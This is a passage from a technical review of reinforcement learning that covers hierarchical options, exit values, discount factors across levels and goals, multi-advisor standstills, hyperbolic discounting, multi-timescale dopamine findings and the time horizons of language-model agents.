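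Letting the agent choose again should help little when nothing unexpected happens, and results with simulated robots fit this prediction. When a four-legged robot could choose again, its success rate rose from 49% to 72% in a randomised environment but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version of the task. In a running task with two options, continuing to train with a new choice at every step improved the return by about 0.5%, far less than the variation between runs.

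Commitment is still useful during training. In the two settings where Liu and Jing compare learning curves, agents that chose their subtask again at every step from the start of training learned less well. An agent that keeps to a subtask reaches places it would rarely find if it chose again at each step. It also gathers complete examples of the subtask, whereas an interrupted attempt may end with actions that belong to a different one.

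Liu and Jing therefore recommend that the agent commit to subtasks while collecting experience, but use that experience to learn the value of reconsidering its choice of subtask. After training, the agent reconsiders its choice at every step.

They also tried training in two stages. The agent first learned its options under commitment, then kept them fixed while it learned to choose among them at every step. This did worse than the recommended method in ten of the twelve combinations. A possible reason is that the options were suited to the old top level, and the new one called them in situations where the old one had rarely used them.

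### When reconsidering makes things worse

Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step is at least as good as any other schedule if the top level's choices were optimal under the old schedule. The proof also requires either that the hierarchy has only two levels or that the top level can directly call every subtask available to the levels below it.

Hierarchies with more levels may not meet this requirement, and then it matters whether the levels have different rewards. Suppose a robot's top level is rewarded for delivering a parcel in as few steps as possible, and it can call "deliver" or "charge". The "deliver" level is rewarded for driving smoothly, and it chooses between a ramp and a lift. It chose the ramp because the lift was busy, and the robot is now six steps from the customer. The lift has just become free, but that route would take nine steps from the robot's current position.

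If the top level chooses again, it can call "charge", which would take even longer, or "deliver", which would switch to the smoother lift. Both are worse than letting the robot finish the ramp. Choosing again would cause no loss if the top level could call "use the ramp" directly, or if the "deliver" level were rewarded for arriving quickly. The loss in this case comes from giving the two levels different rewards and letting the middle level choose the route.

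### Subtasks that ignore what comes next

Subtasks can also create conflict when the agent never has a reason to interrupt them. Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal outside.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The robot divides the task into "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and each step gives a reward of -1. "Leave the room" ends at either door, so the best policy for that subtask is to take the nearer one. Even if the robot then does the second subtask as well as it can, the whole journey takes 11 steps, compared with 7 through the other door.

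Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls a policy of this kind *recursively optimal*, meaning that it performs each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given how it performs the subtasks below. A *hierarchically optimal* policy performs the whole task as well as the hierarchy allows, even if it performs some subtasks worse by their own measures. In this example, the hierarchically optimal policy takes the far door.

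Even the hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible one. If the room also had a hatch that cut the shortest journey to the goal to 5 steps, but no subtask let the agent use it, the hierarchically optimal journey would still take 7 steps and the recursively optimal one 11.

Choosing a subtask again at every step doesn't solve the problem, because "leave the room" is still the right choice and that subtask's own policy leads to the wrong door.

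Changing the discount factor doesn't remove the conflict either. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty for the subtask is 1.9 through the near door and 3.44 through the far one, but for the whole journey it is 6.86 through the near door and 5.22 through the far one. At any γ between 0 and 1, the near door scores better on the subtask and the far door scores better on the whole task, so the conflict remains even when both levels use the same γ. It arises because the subtask's score counts only the steps up to the door.

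### Adding exit values

The agent makes the right choice if the subtask's score includes an *exit value*, which is how much the state where the subtask ends is worth to the whole task. The near door is nine steps from the goal, so its exit value is −9, and the far door's is −3. "Leave the room" now scores −2 − 9 = −11 for the near door and −4 − 3 = −7 for the far door, so the agent chooses the far door.

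With discounting, the agent multiplies each exit value by γ to the power of the number of steps it took to reach that exit, as with any option. The agent then prefers the far door at every γ between 0 and 1, because the penalties for the whole journey stop after seven steps instead of eleven.

Exit values don't have to be exact. In this example, any two values work as long as the far door's is more than 2 higher. But Dietterich notes that the programmer has to guess how desirable each end state is relative to the others, which can be difficult. He mentions a method by Dean and Lin that revises such guesses automatically during learning.

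A small exit value may be enough to change a planner's choice, as with the robot that had to deliver a single parcel. With γ = 0.9, its delivery planner scored 0.81 for leaving at once and 0.729 for charging first. Suppose arriving with a flat battery has an exit value of 0 and arriving with charge has an exit value of v. The scores become 0.81 and 0.729 × (1 + v), so charging first is better if the remaining charge is worth more than a ninth of a delivery (v > 1/9).

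The subtask "Leave the room" rewards the agent for finishing, regardless of what finishing leads to. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the designer made the opposite mistake by carelessly adding a bonus for reaching a subgoal, on top of the value it already had from leading to the goal.

Dietterich explains that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they had studied subtasks with only one possible end state. If the robot can leave only through the near door, the exit value is the same however it gets there, so only the cost of the trip matters. A designer can therefore replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, "go to the near door" and "go to the far door". The level above then learns that these lead to totals of −11 and −7, and chooses the far door.

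But the end state has to be the same in every respect that matters. "Drive to the customer" always ends at the same location, but the robot can arrive with different amounts of charge, so the subtask still needs an exit value.

### Why designers may leave exit values out

An exit value makes a subtask depend on the task it serves. If the goal moves to the other side of the building, the near door may become the better exit, and the robot has to change how it leaves the room. Without exit values, the robot can use the same "leave the room" subtask for every goal, though it won't always leave by the best door.

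If the room has 20 squares and there are 10 possible goals, a policy with exit values may need 200 entries, one for each combination of square and goal. The simpler policy needs only 20, and the robot can practise it whatever its goal.

This is partly why Dietterich made his choice. His MAXQ method defines each subtask by a rule for when it is finished and a local reward, so the subtask can ignore anything that doesn't affect either. For example, a robot's route to a place often doesn't depend on what it is carrying. In his experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary non-hierarchical learning when it could ignore such details. When it couldn't, it performed about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality in exchange for the faster learning.

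Dietterich recovers some of the loss after training by having the agent look one step ahead and choose each action using the values it has learned for the whole task, instead of following each subtask to the end. He found many problems in which the improvement was worth the extra learning. More learning is needed because this agent must know the value of every state at every level, while an agent that finishes its subtasks needs values at the higher levels only for states where a subtask can start or end.

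A robot that looks one step ahead may still not head for the far door, because the value of a step towards it depends on what the robot would do next. If the near door is still closer after that step, "leave the room" would turn the robot around, so the step looks like a waste of time.

### When one level sets goals for another

In *feudal* reinforcement learning, a high level chooses goals and a low level learns to reach them. For example, the high level might choose a square on a map every ten steps, and the low level would earn a reward for reaching it. Liu and Jing explain that such goals usually have an exit value of zero, so the low level learns independently of the high level's values. With options, the exit value can instead be the end state's value to the level above.

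Feudal learning is also difficult because each level's problem changes as the other learns. Suppose the high level chooses a doorway as a goal before the low level has learned to walk through rooms. The low level fails to reach it, so the high level learns that the doorway is a poor choice. The low level may later be able to reach the doorway easily, which leaves the high level's estimate out of date. When the high level changes its choices, the low level has to practise different goals from different starting points.

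Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two levels can still converge. Both levels use Q-learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every attempt. Each level has its own discount factor. The high level collects the environment's reward over a fixed number of steps before choosing its next goal, while the designer sets the low level's reward.

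The proof requires the low level to learn faster. More precisely, the size of the high level's adjustments must shrink to nothing relative to the low level's. The argument has three steps:

1. If the high level's estimates stayed fixed, the low level would face an ordinary learning problem, and its estimates would converge to the correct values.
2. Those correct values change smoothly as the high level's estimates change.
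3. If the high level learns slowly enough, the low level has almost caught up at every moment, so the high level can learn as if the low level always gave its best response.

Under these and some other conditions, the estimates at both levels stay bounded and converge with probability 1. For example, the environment must have finitely many states, actions and goals, and each level must keep trying every choice while gradually choosing the best one more often. The policies must also change smoothly with the estimates. This rules out a common exploration method that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch which action looks best.

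Manenti and Iannelli tested the method in a small maze. After about 886 episodes, the agent consistently earned as much reward as an agent that had learned without a hierarchy. Making the high level learn faster sped up training at first, but when it learned too fast, the agent had trouble reaching the best policy, as the proof suggests.

They then moved the goal to another room. An agent that had already learned to reach the old goal needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the new task, compared with about 8,620 for one starting from scratch. While the experienced agent retrained, only its high level explored, and its low level always took the action it rated best. Manenti and Iannelli think the low level had probably retained useful skills for reaching goals, which would support the argument for reusable subtasks.

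### Why a stable outcome may not be the best one

Manenti and Iannelli also describe learning as a game in which each level is a player with its own reward. They show that the levels converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can improve its own score if the other's policy stays the same. The outcome is also a *Stackelberg equilibrium* with the high level as leader, which means the high level does as well as it can, given that the low level always responds in the way best for itself.

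Neither property guarantees the best policy for the whole task, because the low level may have a different reward. In the room with two doors, suppose the high level can set the goal "be outside the room" and the low level earns more for getting there sooner. The low level takes the near door, and the robot needs 11 steps to reach its final goal. The low level would earn less by taking the far door, and the high level can't set a goal that would change this. The outcome is therefore both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium, although the robot could reach its final goal in 7 steps through the far door.

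More precise goals can remove this loss. If the high level can choose either door as a goal, it chooses the far one. But it may still be unable to control how the low level gets there. Suppose the direct route to the door crosses a wet patch in one step, and going around takes three. If the environment gives a penalty of 1 per step and an extra penalty of 5 for the risk of slipping on the patch, the reward is −6 for crossing and −3 for going around. A low level rewarded only for speed crosses the patch. If the high level chooses a goal only every ten steps, it can't guide the robot around the patch.

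A designer can instead give the low level some of the environment's reward. If the low level also receives the extra penalty of 5, it goes around the patch. Manenti and Iannelli found that adding the environment's reward in different proportions made the agent learn faster. Even without this addition, the hierarchical agent matched an ordinary one in their maze, so the experiment shows faster learning but not a better final policy.

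Their low level keeps learning after each goal ends, so it also takes later goals into account, unlike a subtask whose score ends when the agent reaches the door. Its discount factor determines how many later goals matter. If the high level sets a goal every five steps, a low level with γ = 0.9 looks about two goals ahead. It might finish one goal in a position that lets it reach the next one quickly. But it would still judge that position by its own reward, so a longer horizon wouldn't teach it to avoid the wet patch.

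### Giving each level its own discount factor

Two levels can disagree even if they both receive the environment's full reward. Suppose the goal is five steps away and worth 10. The agent can collect a prize of 1 at the first step, but doing so delays its arrival by two steps.

| Discount factor | Go straight to the goal | Collect the prize first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 5.90 | 5.68 |

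If the low level uses γ = 0.5 and the high level uses γ = 0.9, the low level makes a detour to collect the prize, even though going straight to the goal has a higher value under the high level's discount factor. If both use 0.9, going straight to the goal is best for both levels, and if both use 0.5, collecting the prize is. Equal discount factors remove this conflict but not the conflict over the two doors.

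Still, a designer may have good reasons to use different discount factors. Learning is often easier with a low one, but the agent as a whole may need to look far ahead. *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) points out that ordinary options don't solve this problem. They let an agent plan in fewer, larger steps, but an option that takes 100 time steps still multiplies the value of its end state by γ¹⁰⁰. At γ = 0.95, that leaves less than 1% of the value.

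For example, suppose an agent can follow one option to a state worth 1, five steps away, or another to a state worth 2, twenty steps away. With γ = 0.95, their discounted values at the start are 0.77 and 0.72, so the agent chooses the state with the smaller undiscounted value. It would need a γ above 0.955 to prefer the other. If both distances doubled, it would need a γ above 0.977, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 44 steps instead of 22.

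Using the average reward wouldn't settle the choice either, because if each prize ends the task, the average over an endless future is zero in both cases.

Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore use three discount factors where ordinary options use one. The first discounts rewards the agent collects during an option. The second discounts the value of the state where the option ends, once for each step the option takes. The third applies once per decision, however long the option lasts.

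If the second factor is 1, only the number of decisions affects the value of the end state. With a factor of 0.95 per decision, the smaller prize above is worth 0.95 and the larger one 1.90, so the agent chooses the larger one at any distance.

They tested this in a grid with prizes of 1 and 2 at different distances from the start. An agent with ordinary discounting did worse as the grid grew, because the larger prize eventually became too distant. An agent with per-decision discounting did equally well at every size. In another task, the agent could go left for one large reward or right for a series of smaller rewards with a higher total. When the factor for end states was higher than the factor for rewards within options, the agent quickly learned to go right, even if it discounted rewards within options very heavily.

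The change can also make learning more reliable. Suppose an option takes 10 steps half the time and 30 steps otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the weight on its end state is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.04 after 30, so an agent that has tried the option only a few times may badly misjudge its value. If duration doesn't affect the weight, this source of error disappears. A higher discount factor usually makes estimates less reliable, but here, once the factor is high enough, raising it further can make them more reliable. Harutyunyan and colleagues found this pattern in Four Rooms too.

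### What per-decision discounting changes

The new factors may give the agent a different goal. If a trip of 1,000 steps and a trip of 2 steps each take one decision, the agent discounts their end states equally, so it would accept the longer trip for a reward only 1% larger. That may be fine if the designer chose the original discount factor only to make learning easier, but it would be a mistake if the factor stood for a real preference for earlier rewards or a 1% risk of breaking down at every step. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that a suitable per-decision factor can completely remove the difference between the two goals, but the agent then has its original horizon again and values everything as it did under ordinary discounting.

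The agent's choices also depend on how the designer has divided the task. With a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, a prize of 2 at the end of one option is worth 1.90. If the designer splits the same journey into 15 shorter options, the prize is worth only about 0.93, and the agent prefers a prize of 1 that it can reach with a single option, which is worth 0.95, even though the prizes and distances haven't changed.

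This approach is also hard to combine with choosing again at every step. An agent that chooses again at every step also applies the per-decision discount factor at every step. This is ordinary discounting, so the agent may again choose the smaller, nearer prize. To preserve the longer horizon, it would have to keep counting the whole option as one decision, even though it could abandon the option at any time.

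## Experiments with small reinforcement learning agents

In a small simulated world, researchers can change one of an agent's goals or discount factors and measure how its behaviour changes. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent with a separate learner, or *adviser*, for each goal. At every step, each adviser estimates the value of every available action for its own goal. The agent adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

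Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied this arrangement in 2003 under the name *Q-decomposition*, with racing and scheduling as examples. It is appealing because several small problems are often easier to learn than one large one. When Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 positions from a fruit-collecting game, a network that learned a separate value for each fruit progressed faster than one that learned the value of the best route through all of them. But performance dropped sharply as γ approached 1.

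### Why the agent may wait forever

Suppose an agent can achieve goal 1 for a reward of r₁, achieve goal 2 for a reward of r₂, or wait for one step. Achieving either goal ends the task.

| Action | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve goal 1 | r₁ | 0 | r₁ |
| Achieve goal 2 | 0 | r₂ | r₂ |
| Wait | γr₁ | γr₂ | γ(r₁ + r₂) |

Adviser 1 values waiting at γr₁ because it assumes the agent will achieve goal 1 at the next step. Adviser 2 makes the same assumption about goal 2. The total for waiting therefore includes both rewards, although the agent can collect only one.

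The agent waits if γ(r₁ + r₂) exceeds both r₁ and r₂. If the rewards are equal, it waits whenever γ is above 0.5. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. If one reward is three times the other, the agent waits when γ is above 0.75. A planner that considered the goals together would value waiting at γ times the larger reward, which is always less than the value of taking that reward now.

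Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide whether to eat or drink first. The donkey's options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it, but the agent's scores clearly favour waiting, and occasional random choices don't correct them.

The advisers already share a discount factor, so giving them equal horizons would not remove this conflict. If their factors differed and the rewards were equal, the agent would wait whenever the two factors added up to more than 1. It would wait with factors of 0.9 and 0.3, and also with 0.6 for both. The conflict arises because the advisers plan separately, and longer horizons make it worse by making both advisers more willing to put off acting. For the robot with repeated deliveries, by contrast, a longer horizon brought the planners into agreement.

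### Three pieces of fruit

The same problem can arise when the agent could achieve all its goals. In another example, an agent stands with a wall to the south and a piece of fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each piece is worth 1, and the agent can't move diagonally. Moving towards one piece therefore takes the agent further from the other two.

A piece of fruit that the agent reaches on its second move is worth γ. If the agent walks into the wall instead, it stays in place, and each of the three advisers gives an estimate of γ² for collecting its fruit one step later, for a total of 3γ². If the agent moves towards one piece, that adviser's estimate is γ and the other two are γ³ each, for a total of γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall scores higher for any γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, it scores 2.43, compared with 2.36 for moving towards a piece of fruit.

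Both scores are too high. Collecting all three pieces takes the agent ten moves and is worth only 1.88 at γ = 0.9. Walking into the wall first reduces this to 1.69. Unlike the two goals in the earlier example, these three can all be achieved together, but the agent still pursues none of them.

Laroche and colleagues prove that such standstills can't occur if, for every adviser, no action is worse than losing a turn. This holds in some scheduling problems, where working on one job doesn't set another back, but not when the agent has to move around. If the agent can undo every move and never receives a negative reward, a sufficiently low γ also prevents standstills. With four possible moves, γ ≤ 1/3 is always low enough.

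### What the advisers assume

The trouble comes from each adviser's assumption about what the agent will do next. Laroche and colleagues compared three assumptions:

- *Egocentric* advisers assume that the agent will do whatever is best for their own goal.
- *Agnostic* advisers assume that the agent will act at random.
- *Empathic* advisers try to predict what the agent will do after adding up all the estimates.

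In the two-goal example, if both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.9, acting is always worth 1. Waiting scores 1.8 with egocentric advisers, 0.86 with agnostic ones and 0.9 with empathic ones. The empathic score is correct. If the agent will achieve goal 1 next, adviser 1's value for waiting is 0.9 and adviser 2's is 0, for a total of 0.9.

The researchers tested the three methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man game set in a maze with 76 positions. At the start, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of containing fruit. The agent earns 1 point for each piece it eats and loses 10 if it touches one of two randomly moving ghosts. A game ends after 300 steps or when all the fruit is gone. Each possible piece of fruit and each ghost has its own adviser. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but a fruit adviser uses only the agent's position and whether its own piece is still there.

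| Advisers | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | near the best possible score |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes close |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | rarely eats all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | near the best possible score, but has trouble with the last pieces |

The egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 still avoided ghosts perfectly, so it had learned how to move around the maze. It stood still because standing still scored highest. The agnostic agent stayed too far from the ghosts because its advisers treated walking into one as just as likely as any other move.

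A short horizon worked well here partly because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, but it also made the agent sensitive to errors. At γ = 0.4, a piece of fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.0001, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the empathic agent did better than the short-sighted egocentric one, even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

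Empathic advisers provably lead to the best overall policy if each of them sees the full state of the game. In Pac-Boy, each adviser sees only part of it, so a fruit adviser has to predict what the agent will do without information about where the other fruit is. The proof therefore doesn't apply to Pac-Boy, although training converged in all the experiments. Giving each adviser the full state would make the proof apply, but it would also remove much of the reason for having separate advisers, which is that each has a small problem to solve.

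### An agent that keeps postponing

An agent with one goal can also wait forever because of how it discounts future rewards. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning agent that knows exactly how its environment works, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its mistakes. At any step, the agent can either take a reward of 4 or choose another action, which yields 1,000 the sixth time in a row it is chosen. Over 200 steps, taking the small rewards earns 792, while repeating the other action earns 33,000.

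With a fixed discount factor, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and always went for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched back and forth, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in its search. A perfect planner would change strategy at about γ = 0.36. The agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier, as the theory of fixed discount factors predicts.

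They also tried eleven versions of hyperbolic discounting, and with one of them the agent endlessly postponed going for the large reward. At every step, it planned to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. It did this 200 times and earned 792.

The experiment shows that a planning agent can behave this way, but the settings are hard to interpret. The paper's formula gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt). Under that formula, the reward of 1,000 is large enough that the agent should have set out at once for every κ tested. A larger κ should also make the agent more short-sighted, but Lamont and colleagues report the opposite. The program may have used a different function than the one in the paper.

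The printed formula leads to postponement if the large reward is 100 instead of 1,000. With κ = 1 and a plan of ten steps, setting out for the large reward at once is worth 18.6, while taking the small reward first is worth 19.6. The agent therefore takes the small reward, and it does so again at the next step because the scores are the same.

### Acting on a mixture of horizons

Hyperbolic discounting can be useful when an agent makes only one choice and doesn't know how risky its environment is. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built an agent that learns values for many discount factors at once. A weighted mixture of fixed discount factors can produce hyperbolic discounting, so the agent acts on a weighted sum of these values. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson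 and Redish (2009) had modeled animal learning similarly, using many small agents, each with its own discount factor.

Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and then follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. The agent risks dying at every step. This risk is constant within an episode but varies between episodes, averaging about 5% per step, and the agent can't observe it.

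The table shows what some of the paths are really worth, as well as the values that two fixed discount factors give them.

| Path | Steps | True expected reward | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

Paths 4 and 5 are tied for best. An agent with γ = 0.975 correctly chooses path 4, but it overestimates the value of the shorter paths and underestimates the value of the longest one. An agent with γ = 0.99 wrongly chooses path 7. Setting γ from the average risk also fails, because it gives a γ of about 0.95, which leads the agent to choose path 3.

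The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, and the best agent with a single discount factor had an error of 0.566. This test favoured the hyperbolic agent, whose discount function exactly matched the distribution of risks. When Fedus and colleagues drew the risks from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266. The agent makes only one decision in Pathworld, so the experiment can't show whether it would later abandon its plan.

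They next added the method to Rainbow, then a strong learning agent for Atari video games. The new version scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned values for the same discount factors but used only one to choose its actions, and it did nearly as well. The benefit came from learning about several horizons, and acting on a hyperbolic mixture made no significant difference. The comparison used only three training runs per game.

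### Splitting one horizon into several

In *Separating value functions across time-scales*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) also used several horizons for learning while their agent pursued a single goal with a single discount factor. Their method learns the value at a low discount factor and then how the values at higher factors differ from it.

For example, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 1.25 at γ = 0.5 and 7.29 at γ = 0.9. The agent learns 1.25 as one part and the difference, 6.04, as another. It adds the two before choosing an action, so if both are correct, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with γ = 0.9.

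The difference can be learned step by step because it satisfies its own equation. If V is the value at the lower discount factor and W is the difference, then

W now = (γ_high − γ_low) × V at the next step + γ_high × W at the next step.

One step closer to the reward, V is 2.5 and W is 5.6. The formula gives 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, as it should. The agent can learn the short-term part quickly and use it to estimate the long-term part.

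Romoff and colleagues tested the method on nine difficult Atari games. They used γ = 0.99 for the whole value and repeatedly halved the horizon to get the smaller parts. The results depended on how often a game gave rewards.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | Ordinary agent's score | Split agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 29,074 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,273 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,428 |
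| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 396 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,118 |

In Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, the long-term part of the agent relied on short-term estimates that contained little useful information. Raising the shortest horizon brought the results back to the ordinary agent's level. The different horizons therefore interfered with learning, even though the agent had only one goal. A designer who saw only the low scores could easily mistake this for a conflict between short-term and long-term goals.

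*Composite Q-learning* (2019) extended the approach to Q-learning, although only in a version that updates from one step at a time.

### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

More recent research suggests that brains also learn on several timescales. Dopamine neurons are active when an animal receives more reward than it expected, or a signal that reward is coming. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that arrived 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later, and recorded from 50 dopamine neurons.

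The neurons responded less to smells that signalled a longer wait, but the response fell faster in some neurons than in others. A fixed discount factor generally fit a single neuron's responses better than a hyperbolic function did. A neuron's discount factor in this task was correlated with its discount factor in a second task, so the discount factor seems to be a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a related pattern in rats, where dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a brain region, reflected different time horizons.

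Masset and colleagues also used simulations to show why such diversity is useful. An agent needs at least two discount factors to distinguish a small reward soon from a large reward later. For example, a reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 5.90 at γ = 0.9 and 0.78 at γ = 0.6. The first value is about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times the second whatever the size of the reward, so the agent can use this ratio to work out that the delay is five steps.

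In the main simulation, an agent moved along a track of 15 states, one of which held a reward. Agents that each used three discount factors could predict when the reward would come, even before they had finished learning. They could also calculate the reward's value under hyperbolic discounting. When small random rewards made the values unreliable, the agents could rely on short horizons for near rewards and long horizons for distant ones.

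In these agents, a second network receives all the different values as information and learns what to do for the task at hand, rather than adding the values up to choose actions. Several horizons can therefore exist within one agent without causing conflict over what to do. The recordings show that mouse brains contain this information, but not how the brain uses it to choose between an early reward and a later one, because the mice in the smell task only had to wait for their water.

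### Two goals at a traffic intersection

In the experiments with several horizons described so far, the agents had a single source of reward. In *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management*, Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues (2022) gave an agent two goals with different horizons. The agent controls a car approaching an intersection without traffic lights. It has to reach the intersection at a scheduled time and at the highest possible speed, while keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

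The car in front randomly decided every two seconds whether to accelerate, brake or keep its speed, so the agent couldn't plan far ahead for a safe gap. But the scheduled arrival could be 20 to 32 seconds away. With simulation steps of 0.2 seconds, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of two seconds. An arrival reward 20 seconds away has a weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

Gunarathna and colleagues compared agents that used the same discount factor for both goals with an agent that used 0.9 for the gap and 1 for the arrival.

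| Discount factors | Keeping a safe gap | Arriving on time and at speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both | learned to follow the car in front | often failed |
| 1 for both | stayed much too far behind | often failed |
| 0.9 and 1 | did best | did best |

Using the same horizon for both goals made the results worse, whichever horizon the agent used. At γ = 0.9, the agent probably gave the arrival too little weight until it was too late to adjust. At γ = 1, it did badly because the behaviour of the car in front made distant rewards hard to predict. The researchers scored the agents by their total reward, which an agent with γ = 1 tries to maximise, so no other agent could have beaten it if it had learned perfectly. The shorter horizon for the gap helped the agent learn, and it need not reflect a real preference for earlier safety.

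Gunarathna and colleagues also tested a method that learns the two goals separately and combines them only when choosing an action. It did about as well as the agent with γ = 0.9. They think it failed to learn how the goals affect each other, which is also the problem with egocentric advisers.

Their own method learns one combined value, which raises the problem Pitis studied, that two goals with different discount factors generally can't share a single ordinary reward. The method avoids this by applying one discount factor to the whole future at each step, and switching between 0.9 and 1 depending on whether the agent has just received a reward or penalty for the gap. Each goal therefore keeps its own horizon only approximately. If the agent updates its estimates after every step, the separate factors for the two rewards have no effect, and only the switching matters.

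In simulations of a whole intersection with up to 1,750 cars, no car controlled by this method missed its scheduled time by more than a second. The scheduling system accounted for most of the time saved compared with traffic lights, so this result provides little evidence about discounting.

### Limits on different timescales

Goals can also conflict across timescales without discounting. Mertens and colleagues simulated a firm that schedules work with toxic substances. Each of its three employees does one of three tasks each day for 30 days. A skilled employee receives a smaller dose from the same task. Harm rises steeply when a daily dose exceeds about 25 units or a monthly dose exceeds about 400.

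| | Most toxic task | Middle task | Least toxic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

These are the average daily doses, before random variation. If employee 1 always does the most toxic task and employee 2 the middle one, everyone's average daily dose is below 25 units. But after 30 days, employee 1 has received about 525 units. Sharing the most toxic task reduces this total, but exposes another employee to more than 25 units on some days.

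An agent that considered only daily harm tended to leave employees on the tasks that suited their skills. One that considered each month's total moved them between tasks and kept their monthly totals near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When Mertens and colleagues combined daily, monthly and long-run average harm in one score, the agent protected the two most skilled employees and gave the least skilled one most of the dangerous work. The researchers don't recommend this allocation in practice and suggest the firm needs more employees or better protection.

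All the agents used γ = 1, so matching their discount factors can't reduce the conflict, which arises because a dose that is harmless on one day can become harmful as part of a monthly total. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each kind of harm, with only three training runs, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences in behaviour. The conflict between the limits, however, follows from the doses in the table.

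### From small agents to larger ones

Some of these results don't depend on the size of the agent. Any system will overvalue waiting in the same way if it adds up separate estimates that each assume a different next action. A larger neural network might estimate each goal's value more accurately, but accurate egocentric estimates are what cause the agent to stand still.

It is harder to know whether a larger agent works this way. In Pac-Boy, the researchers wrote the rule that adds up the advisers' estimates. A single large network trained on the combined reward may learn to consider its goals together, but Pac-Boy doesn't show how likely that is. The experiments also can't show how often conflicts would occur elsewhere. One of Lamont and colleagues' eleven hyperbolic agents postponed forever, but the proportion would have been different with other rewards or settings.

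The equal-horizon test is also easier to carry out on a small agent, where a researcher can just change γ. In a larger trained agent, the goals may have horizons that nobody set, and retraining it with a different γ may also change its skills and its knowledge of the world. As the agents at the intersection showed, even a small agent can fail at a long-term goal because it couldn't learn to predict the future, rather than because it gave the future too little weight. To tell which is the cause, a researcher has to check separately whether the agent can predict the long-term consequences of its actions and whether it uses those predictions when it chooses what to do.

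## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. To turn one into an agent, a developer lets the model write commands, runs them, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Each exchange is called a *turn*. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

Researchers could usually identify the number that set the time horizon in the smaller agents. Language-model agents often have no such number, and when they do, other parts of the system also affect how far ahead they look.

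### Where the horizon comes from

An agent's time horizon comes partly from its training. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that have a maximum length. If the score ignores everything after turn 50, the agent has a fixed deadline, unless the developer adds to the score an estimate of the reward the agent would have received later.

Training may also use a discount factor, whose effect depends on whether it applies once per turn or once per token. For example, if a reward arrives after ten turns of 200 tokens each, γ = 0.99 reduces its weight to about 90% of the original when applied per turn, and to about two billionths when applied per token.

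In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) define the problem with a separate discount factor for each goal. Their agents have to answer questions correctly while making few calls to tools such as search engines. But both rewards arrive at the end of the episode, and the training method ranks whole episodes by these rewards, so the discount factors don't affect the ranking.

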